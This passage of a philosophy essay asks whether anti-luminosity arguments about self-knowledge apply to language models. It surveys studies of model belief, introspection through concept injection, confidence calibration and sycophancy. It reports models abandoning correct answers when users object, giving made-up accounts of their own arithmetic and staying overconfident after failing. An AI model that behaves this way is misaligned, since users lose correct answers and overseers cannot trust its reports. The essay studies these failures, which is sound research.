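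The comparison also depends on which mental conditions the norms mention. Srinivasan reports that she is less certain about her own mind when she turns from feelings to conditions that philosophers care about, such as having a particular credence in a claim, or a claim's having a particular probability on her evidence. She says that very often no amount of careful introspection seems likely to settle whether these conditions obtain. The equal weight view relies on credences, and the revised norm for accessible evidence relies on probabilities on the evidence. She would probably find it easier to tell that an answer of 450 dollars is more than the whole bill than to tell whether either kind of condition obtains.

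## Whether the argument covers language models

A language model that has just answered "45 dollars" may be no better able than Srinivasan to tell how confident it is. On the *general-predicament view*, the model's lack of access is an instance of the limit that Williamson found in people. On the *special-defect view*, the model's lack of access differs from ours in a way that affects how the model should respond when a user says "that is wrong".

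Williamson and Srinivasan wrote about people, so any extension of their argument to models is an inference from their premises. The general-predicament view could rest on this argument:

1. A norm for disagreement requires a model to do something if and only if some condition obtains, such as the model's being confident in its answer.
2. The condition can fade out over a series of very similar cases.
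3. If a model judges in one case that the condition obtains, it has some disposition to judge the same, with similar confidence, in any very similar case.
4. Knowledge must be safe, so a model doesn't know that the condition obtains if it could easily have judged, or almost judged, that it did when it didn't.
5. So in some cases the condition obtains and the model is not in a position to know it.
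6. So the model can't always tell what the norm requires.
7. People can't always tell either, for the same reasons.
8. So a model's lack of access is an instance of a limit on all thinkers.

The third line is Srinivasan's premise about dispositions, with a model in place of a person. She defends it as a fact about creatures like us, so it needs separate support for models. The last step is also weak, because models could share a small gap in access with people and have a much larger one of their own. The argument also assumes that models can believe and know things, which many people deny.

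### Do models believe or know anything?

The most sceptical position is that a model's "yes" doesn't mean anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for this because words need a speaker's intentions to give them meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several replies, including the view that a model's words inherit their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. That may work well for "Paris", but it helps less with "I am sure", because even if those words mean the same as when a person says them, whether they are true depends on the model.

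Others accept that the words have meaning but deny that the model knows anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers who use the term "instrumental knowledge" to avoid confusing a model's abilities with human states of mind. It also describes cognitive scientists who go further and hold that models know nothing in the human sense.

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain why a model's good answers don't settle whether it knows or believes anything. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Falsely believing that you are head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake, but imagining it is not.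 In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model only to predict how text continues, so a state inside it can serve that purpose perfectly while representing something false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs. But developers usually go on to train it on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters reward truthfulness, some of its states may acquire the function of being true, and could then be beliefs.

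Hofweber and colleagues mention the worry that raters can reward only what they *take* to be true. This could matter a lot in a disagreement. A rater who is convinced that the share is 43 dollars will prefer a model that gives up its answer of 45 when she objects. Training on her ratings would tie the model's states to what people accept, which isn't quite the tie to truth that belief requires.

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They consider the objection that it can't know anything because it has no justification, and reply that it has evidence that justifies its beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories of belief it considers allow language agents to have beliefs. One of these is dispositionalism, on which believing something is having suitable dispositions, such as dispositions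 to behave in certain ways.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test how useful it is to describe models as believers. From a model's answers to some questions about a case, they infer a single number, which they treat as its degree of belief and use to predict its other answers and choices. This works well for the most capable models and badly for weak ones. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with these results and still deny that the number is a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard, which requires a representation inside the model that tracks the truth, is coherent, works in the same way across subjects and guides what the model writes. According to Millière and Buckner, current methods of measuring beliefs don't meet that standard. Keeling and Street (2024),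 in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive.

The anti-luminosity argument needs only a fairly thin notion of belief. It requires states that can be true or false and that the model relies on, and a difference between being right safely and being right by luck. A single number that predicts what a capable model will do in many different settings seems to meet the first requirement. If models have no beliefs even in this thin sense, the general-predicament view fails, because something without beliefs, such as a dictionary, isn't in Ann's predicament. The special-defect view would also need restating, since the problem wouldn't be that a model has poor access to its beliefs.

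Treating the model as one believer may also be a mistake. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that the many mechanisms inside a model complicate any attribution of belief or knowledge to the model as a whole. One mechanism might compute that the share is 45 while another produces the sentence "I am fairly sure". If so, it may be unclear what it would mean for the model as a whole to know how sure it is.

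### A hundred versions of one conversation

A model writes by giving a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next and converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose that after some question "yes" gets a probability of 42%, "no" gets 38% and all other continuations together get 20%. Hofweber and colleagues propose to measure credence by the share of assent among all the answers that either assent or dissent. Counting only "yes" and "no", that is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.38), or 0.525. The share depends only on how far the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no". If the difference is *x*, the share is

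1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

which is a logistic curve, nearly flat close to 0 and 1 and steepest in the middle.

Suppose a model has answered 45 dollars and a user presents evidence against that answer. There are 100 versions of the conversation, each with slightly more evidence than the one before. The model still favours 45 over every other answer in only the first 50. In each version, the user asks whether the model still favours 45. *x* falls in steps of 0.2, from 9.9 in version 1 to −9.9 in version 100.

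| Version | *x* | Share for "yes" | Does the model still favour 45? | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 99.995% | Yes | Yes |
| 35 | 3.1 | 95.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | 2.9 | 94.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 49 | 0.3 | 57.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 0.1 | 52.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 51 | −0.1 | 47.5% | No | No |
| 52 | −0.3 | 42.6% | No | No |
| 100 | −9.9 | 0.005% | No | No |

These figures are as favorable to luminosity as Berker's freezons, since the more likely answer is true in all 100 versions. That answer changes from "yes" to "no" between versions 50 and 51, while the model's confidence drops by only 5 points.

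Suppose first that the model always gives the likelier answer and that its answer expresses a belief. It then never has a false belief in the series. It violates belief-safety only if, in some other, very similar conversation, it would say "yes" when it no longer favours 45. In version 51, a change of wording that raised *x* by just over 0.1 would be enough, provided that it didn't also restore the model's preference for 45. One would have to test whether small changes of wording have this effect.

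Confidence-safety rules out knowledge in version 50 without any rewording, because in version 51 the model is almost as confident that it favours 45 when in fact it doesn't. So the example bears mainly on confidence-safety, and someone who rejects that requirement, as Berker does, can say that the model knows in version 50 what it favours. Someone who accepts the requirement needn't conclude that the model is often ignorant. If "slightly lower" confidence means up to 5 points lower, version 50 is the only one of the first 50 that fails the requirement, because in version 49 the model's confidence is about 10 points above its confidence in version 51.

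If Goldstein and Waxman are right that knowledge requires high confidence, the model is ignorant more often, and safety explains little of its ignorance. If the required confidence is 95%, the model doesn't know that it favours 45 in any of versions 36 to 50.

The result does not depend on putting the border at 50%. A logistic curve is steepest there, so the example already places the border where neighbouring versions differ most. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a test for belief that may call for a higher border. On this test, which is similar to Eric Schwitzgebel's, a model believes something if it *consistently* says so when asked, and 52.5% is hardly consistent. If the belief and the preference both ended at 95%, the border would fall between versions 35 and 36, where confidence drops by less than one point.

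The argument changes if the model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots often do. In version 51 it would then falsely say "yes" 47 or 48 times in 100. Whether this threatens what it knows in version 50 depends on its method. 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions*, which discusses John Hawthorne's work on Williamson's theory of safety, explains that only errors by the *same method* count. If I see that something is so, it doesn't matter that someone could have lied to me about it. A false "yes" is an error by the model's method if that method is to draw at random, but if the method is to give the likelier answer, the unlucky draws don't count. 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology* reports that philosophers also disagree about which cases are close, with some going by similarity and others by what could easily have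 gone wrong. Versions 50 and 51 are similar on any account, but if the user was reading from a fixed script, version 51 might not easily have happened.

### Does a model's confidence ever jump?

A language model may seem more likely than a person to have the sudden drop in confidence that would make a condition luminous, because it reads and writes separate tokens and a user can make it always choose the most probable one.

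The choice of answer depends partly on a setting called temperature. The model divides each score by the temperature before converting it into a probability, so a low temperature exaggerates small differences. For the two versions at the border the effect is as follows:

| Temperature | "Yes" in version 50 | "Yes" in version 51 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5 points |
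| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 points |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | nearly 100 points |

In the limit as the temperature approaches zero, the system always chooses the top answer. If confidence is the chance of relying on a claim, as Goldstein and Waxman define it, the drop in this limit is from full confidence to none.

Keeling and Street give a reason to resist this conclusion. If a model has credences, they are presumably in its weights, the numbers fixed in training, whereas the user chooses the temperature. The same weights can produce a drop of 2.5 points or of 100, depending on the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary temperature is the one developers used in training, typically 1, which gives a drop of 5 points in the example. The human case supports them, since Ann can write only one figure on the bill, but nobody infers from this that her confidence in it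 must be all or nothing.

Training can also make a model respond more sharply to changes in its belief. Smolin and Wilder assume that the log-odds of a model's taking an action equal α plus β times the log-odds of its belief. A large β works like a low temperature. If α is 0 and β is 10, a fall in belief from 52.5% to 47.5% cuts the chance of acting from 73% to 27%. Smolin and Wilder kept the temperature at 1 and found that stronger models come closer to acting on a threshold, so this sharpness doesn't come from a user's temperature setting. But a sharp drop makes a condition luminous only if it comes exactly where the condition ends, in every similar case. A model that switched from a firm "yes" to a firm "no" three versions too late would give three confident wrong answers. In weaker models the threshold moves with the wording of the problem and is often higher when the choice takes the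 form of a bet, though this effect largely disappears in the strongest models.

Discrete input doesn't guarantee a jump in a model's confidence either. Because no whole number lies between 87 and 88, the model's confidence could in principle change completely between "Beth got 87 bills right out of 100" and "Beth got 88 right". But a user can always write "875 out of 1,000", and add more digits for smaller steps. Researchers can also bypass the text and change the numbers inside the model in very small steps. If a model did respond quite differently to two nearly identical texts, Srinivasan could say that the cases weren't very similar for that model, since she lets similarity depend partly on what a thinker is disposed to believe.

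A real jump is most likely to come from a model reading its own output. In version 50 it writes "yes, I still favour 45", in version 51 it writes "no", and that answer then influences everything that follows. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities depend substantially on the reasoning it has already written. So a model's statement that it favours 45 might help make itself true, much as Jenkins thinks that taking oneself to be judging makes an acceptance a judgment. Some of a model's commitments could be luminous in this way. Whether it has calculated correctly could not be, because writing "I calculated correctly" doesn't change the calculation.

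Reliability needs separate treatment because a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, whereas a person's reliability declines over a tiring evening. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's case for margins of error fails when the quantity in question has the same value in all close cases. A model that gets 99 in 100 such sums right does so in every close case with the same weights and the same kind of sum, so its belief that it is this reliable could not easily have been false. That isn't enough for knowledge, since the belief might be a lucky hunch, like Norman's about the President. But the model would then lack knowledge because it lacked evidence, which a test record could supply, and not because its reliability changed gradually.

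### Failing in clear cases

Even if the argument covers models, it may explain little of their ignorance. Weatherson observes that the argument's counterexamples to luminosity are always borderline cases. In version 1 of the conversation, the model favours 45 as strongly as it ever will, and nothing in Williamson's reasoning suggests that it should have trouble telling that it does. If it says there that it was only guessing, it makes a kind of mistake that Ann doesn't make when she wakes up freezing.

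The special-defect view can also explain why such mistakes would occur. Training teaches a model to reproduce human language, through mechanisms unlike those people use to speak. Keeling and Street therefore think that a model's reports of its confidence may have a *debunking* explanation, one that doesn't mention any confidence. For example, a model might write "I'm fairly sure" after doing a sum only because people often do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) likewise say in *Looking Inward* that we presume a model's answers about itself are artefacts of its training data, though they report evidence of some privileged access.

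This makes the accuracy of self-reports a poor guide. Suppose a model strongly favours its answer in 70 conversations out of 100 and barely favours it in the other 30. If it always says "I'm sure", 70 of its reports are true. But someone who had never seen the model's answers could do as well by guessing "sure" every time.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a definition that deals with this problem. A model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The model in the example doesn't introspect, because the stranger's guess is just as reliable and takes almost no computation. The definition doesn't require a model to always be right, so a thinker can meet it without any luminous states.

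It also helps to answer a worry about the human side of the comparison. Johnson's *Disjunctive Luminosity* sets out the challenge that if our mental states aren't luminous, it seems we can't have privileged knowledge of them. If that were so, people would have no advantage in knowing their own minds that models could lack. But even if Ann feels cold without knowing it for seven minutes of the morning, she can still be a much better judge of whether she feels cold, over the whole morning, than Beth is from across the room.

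Berker doubts that people's beliefs about their feelings could diverge radically from those feelings after careful reflection, but a model's reports could plausibly diverge that much from its confidence. Nothing obvious prevents developers from training a model to say "I am certain" after every answer, whatever its scores. A defender of luminosity could therefore reject Williamson's argument about people but accept its conclusion about models. On that view, people and models would differ in kind.

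If the special-defect view is right, it affects which norms a model can use. Ann can use the equal weight view on most evenings, because she can usually tell roughly how confident she is. A model whose reports don't depend on its confidence could never use that norm by consulting those reports.

### People fail in clear cases too

Defenders of the general-predicament view can reply that this gives people too much credit. Nour can't say what made her think that her host was racist, and her case isn't borderline. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) acknowledges that people's self-reports are sometimes unreliable. Cappelen and Dever warn against judging models by standards that we would fail. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans have no minds because we can't recall everything that happened 742 days ago.

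People also learn from others how to talk about themselves. A child learns "I'm tired" from adults who say it at bedtime, and may at first repeat it without being tired. So a model's reports aren't necessarily empty just because it learned its phrases from human talk. That depends on whether the model's current state affects which phrase it produces. A child's tiredness eventually affects what the child says, and a model's confidence might come to affect what it says, particularly if developers reward it for saying "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong.

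The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that people always know their own minds except near a border. But it changes the basis of the general-predicament view, because evidence that people and models both fail in clear cases has to come from psychology and from experiments on models, not from Williamson's argument. The failures might also have different causes. Someone who misreports why she chose a pair of socks may still know that she prefers them, whereas a model could be wrong about both its reasons and its preferences.

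### When access is beside the point

On an externalist view, the model may not need access in order to respond well. Under the knowledge disagreement norm, it should keep 45 if doing so would amount to knowledge, even if it can't tell that it would. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can acquire *tacit* knowledge, in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Knowledge of grammar is a familiar example of knowledge that people have but can't state. The norm may or may not cover tacit knowledge, but an externalist has less reason than an internalist to exclude it.

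Lasonen-Aarnio's standard is easier to apply to a model than to a person, because developers can count the cases in which a disposition does well or badly. Suppose that users say "that is wrong" to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. If the model gets 99% of 10,000 easy sums right, users object to 495 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 86% of the answers they object to are right. On the scores used for Lobelia, with each right answer counted as knowledge, the model then averages about 0.6 by holding firm after an objection and 0 by suspending judgment. If it gets 60% of 10,000 hard problems right, users object to 300 right answers and 3,200 wrong ones, and holding firm averages about −1.7.

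So the model should hold firm about easy sums and back down about hard problems. Developers could train it to do this even if everything it said about its own confidence were false. It would resemble the person whose hand goes straight to the pointer although she can't say exactly where it is.

An internalist will object that such a model hasn't *followed* a norm, since nothing in its own view of the situation guides what it does. That is a fair description, but it's hard to see why a user who wants the right share of the bill should mind. A more serious limitation is that the model still has to respond differently to easy sums and hard problems, so something inside it must vary with its chance of being right and affect whether it gives way. Externalists don't require self-reports, but a model that lacked this connection would be defective by their standard too.

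### What the evidence has to show

The general-predicament view predicts that a model's confidence changes gradually across similar texts, and that its judgments about itself are wrong mostly in borderline cases. If they are also wrong in clear cases, the view's defenders need evidence that people misjudge themselves in clear cases about as often, in comparable tasks and for comparable reasons.

The special-defect view needs clear cases in which people succeed and models fail. It also needs evidence about causes, because a report can be true without depending on the state it describes. Millière and Buckner explain that to test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers first check whether they can read it from the numbers inside the model, then change those numbers and see whether the output changes as it should. To test self-reports this way, researchers would raise or lower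 a model's confidence without changing the text. If the model still produced "I'm fairly sure" at every level, its report would not depend on its confidence, even if the report were often true.

For someone who thinks access is irrelevant, the important figures are how often a model keeps right answers and how often it abandons wrong ones when users object. Good self-reports would matter little if the model gave up the right answer, 45, as readily as the wrong one, 43.

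The results could differ for confidence, grounds and reliability. A model might report its confidence accurately and still invent an account of how it reached 45. Given a record of the user's accuracy and its own, it could weigh the two opinions sensibly, but it couldn't reject the user's answer on the basis of its own reasoning, as Ann does with 450.

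## Evidence on self-knowledge in people and language models

Williamson's argument implies small errors near borders. Since the 1970s psychologists have reported much larger ones, in people who seemed not to know why they had just done something. Errors of that size would support the general-predicament view, unless people make them much less often than language models do.

### Stockings and essays

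People can usually give a reason for choosing one product over another. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people arrive at such answers by using theories they already hold about behaviour to pick a plausible cause, rather than by observing their own thinking. On this view, the answer is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. *Stranger than Fiction* reports that shoppers systematically preferred the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. According to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare state that virtually everyone denied the influence of position when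 the researchers asked about it directly.

Although the four-to-one effect is large, it shows up only in the totals, so it may not show that self-knowledge fails in a clear case. A shopper who took the right-hand pair couldn't compare her choice with everyone else's, and since the stockings were identical, her preference was about as borderline as a preference can be. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One might say, for example, that a shopper can know she was thinking about the knit when she chose, without knowing what made her thoughts favour that pair. Early critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

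Another experiment in their review, by Bem and McConnell, is closer to a disagreement. People wrote an essay against their own opinion, and those who believed they had freely chosen to write it moved towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. The shift was substantial, so their error was large, though it was about a past belief rather than a present one. Ann might likewise adopt Beth's 45 and think that she had never believed 43.

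### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants spotted the swap at once on 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional for choices they hadn't made as for ones they had. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

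Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. People missed the swap about equally often in a set of face pairs that raters scored 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and in a set that scored 3.4. That suggests the failures weren't confined to borderline cases, but the similarity scores don't measure how close the choices were, because two faces can look quite different and still be equally attractive. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

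People who don't object when an experimenter swaps their choice may still have noticed the swap. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the experimenters swapped the chosen picture on eight of thirty trials. Participants objected at the time to 56% of the swaps. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants correctly identified 84% of the swapped trials and wrongly picked only about 3% of the others. Nine of the ten participants who had never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened more when the wrong picture appeared, including on trials where they said nothing about it until later.

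The results were less reassuring with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. The 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but later recognised only 29% of those they had let pass, and 26% of all swaps went unmentioned both times. Participants' pupils widened even for these unmentioned swaps. Grassi and colleagues take that as a sign of detection, but people's pupils can react to things they aren't aware of, so the widening doesn't show that the participants *knew* they had the wrong picture.

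In both experiments, people were more likely to object when they had been more confident in their choice. In the experiment with faces, they were also more likely to object when the two faces differed more in attractiveness, which the original experiment did not measure. So at least some choice blindness involves close choices, and the 13% figure is a poor estimate of how often people know what they chose.

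### Choosing a home to rent

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know the grounds for their choices when they can see the possible grounds. Participants made 100 choices between two homes, each described by nine features such as size and kitchen quality, and then rated how much each feature had influenced them. Morris and colleagues inferred the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between the ratings and the actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 when people chose between films. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

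A high correlation could come from common sense about what people want in a home. So Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, who saw all of one person's choices and earned more for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, although the people who had made the choices earned nothing extra for accuracy. This gap is hard to explain without some kind of privileged access.

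People were less accurate about how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which of three mental shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no measure of personality or ability explained the differences.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. Participants saw the features of the homes on the screen and knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing, whereas few shoppers would think to consider a stocking's position on the table. People may be good at telling how much they weighed the things they thought about, but bad at noticing influences that never crossed their minds. If so, Ann can probably say that she rejected 450 dollars because it was more than the whole bill, but she probably can't say that she distrusted Beth's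 answer of 45 because Beth had mumbled it.

Schwitzgebel's case against introspection concerns present experience and relies more on demonstrations than on error rates. Many people think they see clearly well out to the sides. But if you look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the edge of your view, you can't make out the suit until the card is surprisingly close to the centre. Schwitzgebel thinks people get this wrong even when they reflect calmly in good conditions, and the error is much larger than any that Williamson's argument predicts. A defender of introspection could reply that people are wrong about how vision works in general, not about how things look to them at this moment.

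### Planting a thought in a model

Researchers can change a language model's internal state directly and by a chosen amount. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, in response to a request about a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words and added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and identified the concept before it had written the word, so that it couldn't read the answer off its own output.

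Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The same injections did not make the model more likely to say yes when Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no.

At low strengths the model typically detected nothing, which is what Williamson would expect near a border. At high strengths the concept dominated the output, and the model wrote about dust or produced garbled text. But even at the best strength it failed about four times in five, and it missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. With "ocean" injected, it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. This is a failure in a clear case, because the state was strong enough to affect what the model wrote, yet the model did not report it.

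The success rate also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

Smaller models may not pass even this test. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and at first got up to 97% accuracy. But when they asked it whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the injections pushed it towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in small models and says that larger ones may not have it.

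Another experiment by Hahami and colleagues most resembles the cold morning example. They injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger, so a general bias towards "yes" couldn't produce the right answer. The model scored 83% when the strengths were 3 and 7, and 73% when they were 2 and 6, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse when the strengths were only 3 and 5, so its sensitivity is graded, like that of someone comparing rods by eye.

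But the model also failed in cases that weren't close. When the injection came in the later layers, or stages, of its processing, accuracy fell to chance even for the larger gaps. The task is also easier than Ann's in one way, because she has to tell whether she feels cold, not whether she feels colder than she did an hour ago.

Like Grassi's participants, a model may register more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections by default, although its internal signals distinguished them. Changing the prompt raised its detection rate from 0.3% to about 40%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. This suggests that "I don't detect anything" can be a habit of speech learned in training.

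Noticing a change is also different from identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) score the two separately, and models can notice a change but name the wrong concept. A model that could only notice changes could not use a norm about confidence. It might detect that its state had changed after a user's objection, but not whether it had become less sure.

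All these experiments put models in a situation their training did not prepare them for. Nobody has tested people on thoughts that a researcher inserted into their brains at a known strength, so we can't say whether 20% is good or bad by human standards.

### How a model explains its answers

Morris and colleagues mention the steps of mental arithmetic as a standard example of something people can report. Lindsey notes that models can misreport these steps. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model at the time, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

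This is not a borderline case, and it closely fits what Nisbett and Wilson said of people, since the model gave a plausible explanation drawn from common knowledge. But it is a single example, not an error rate, and the model did the sum without writing out any steps. When a model does write out its working first, those steps may be part of how it gets the answer.

An experiment by Lindsey resembles the photograph trick. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. Its judgment about its own reply therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. One could not say the same of the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen. The effect was strongest in Opus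 4 and 4.1.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) also used a planted answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then showed it the wrong answer as its own. The model switched away from the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer. In about a quarter of trials, it kept an obviously wrong answer it had never given. This isn't a fair comparison with the photographs, because the model could reject the planted answer by rechecking the numbers, without knowing anything about its earlier choice.

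The human study with observers has a counterpart in language models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* tests 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can directly measure the probability a model assigns to a piece of text. If a model had privileged access, its answers to questions about language should predict its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model's answers do, but they didn't. This overall measure can't show whether the failures were concentrated in doubtful sentences.

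*Looking Inward*, from 2024, similarly tested models on their own behaviour and did find an advantage for some short answers. It found none when models had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers, which is the self-knowledge a model would most need when a user tells it that it is wrong.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

Researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probability it gives its answer, or by asking it how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities follow the evidence and whether the answer is correct, while reported confidence follows a different internal state, the model's readiness to commit to an answer. Because these reports do reflect an internal state, a purely debunking explanation of them goes too far, but that state is the wrong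 one for applying the equal weight view.

A model's stated confidence also depends on whose answer it is. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than word-for-word identical answers from a user. Elga objects to this kind of favouritism in his horse race example. Because the answers were identical, no subtle difference between them could justify the higher confidence.

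People are not good judges of their own accuracy either. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models, like people, are overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. However, Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found three older models less sensitive to difficulty than people are.

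Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It* describes a study in which people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted football games and Academy Awards, or played a game like Pictionary, and said how well they expected to do. People adjusted their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots did not. One chatbot was terrible at the drawing game and, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, showed no sign of knowing it. A player who has just failed at nearly everything is not a borderline case of a poor player, so this is the clearest result in favour of the special-defect view. The study covered only four chatbots, though, and one of the researchers thought that models might learn their own limits from thousands or millions of trials.

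### When someone objects

Confidence can also affect what a model does even when the model doesn't report it. In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to them. Then they told it what a second, fictitious model had answered and how accurate that model was. In half of the conditions they hid Gemma's first answer from it, so it had to decide afresh.

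When advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed that answer 85% of the time if it was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. With the answer hidden, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. Supporting advice shifted it by about the right amount.

Bayes' theorem also determines when to switch. If the two models' errors are independent, Gemma should keep its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. In fact it needed to be much surer than that:

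| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, by Bayes' theorem | Confidence at which Gemma kept it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss, so the advice in the first row should have made no difference. Gemma also went abruptly from giving way to holding firm. Such a sharp change might have made some condition luminous for the model, but it came in the wrong place. When Gemma was 90% confident and the adviser was right 70% of the time, it should have ended up 79% sure of its own answer, yet it usually switched to the adviser's.

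Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, looked for the same kind of border in much stronger models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each of 240 short stories, they asked each model 21 times whether the narrator had acted wrongly, to see how settled its view was. Then a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, and they compared the model's next answer with its answer when the user said nothing. Across ten models, the user's opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often near a model's own border than on stories where all 21 answers had agreed.

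This only roughly matches the pattern of the cold morning. When given the opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 92 percentage points more often on the ten stories nearest its border, and 17.5 points more often on stories where its answers had been unanimous. Because most stories were unanimous, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models whose answers changed most. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't change at all, near the border or away from it. These differences make it hard to describe a single predicament that all language models share.

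The stories have no agreed right answers, so giving way on them might be reasonable modesty, but arithmetic problems do have right answers. When a user challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a calculation, it usually redid the calculation in writing. When faced with a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. Sonnet did what Ann should do when Beth says 45, which didn't require insight into its original reasoning.

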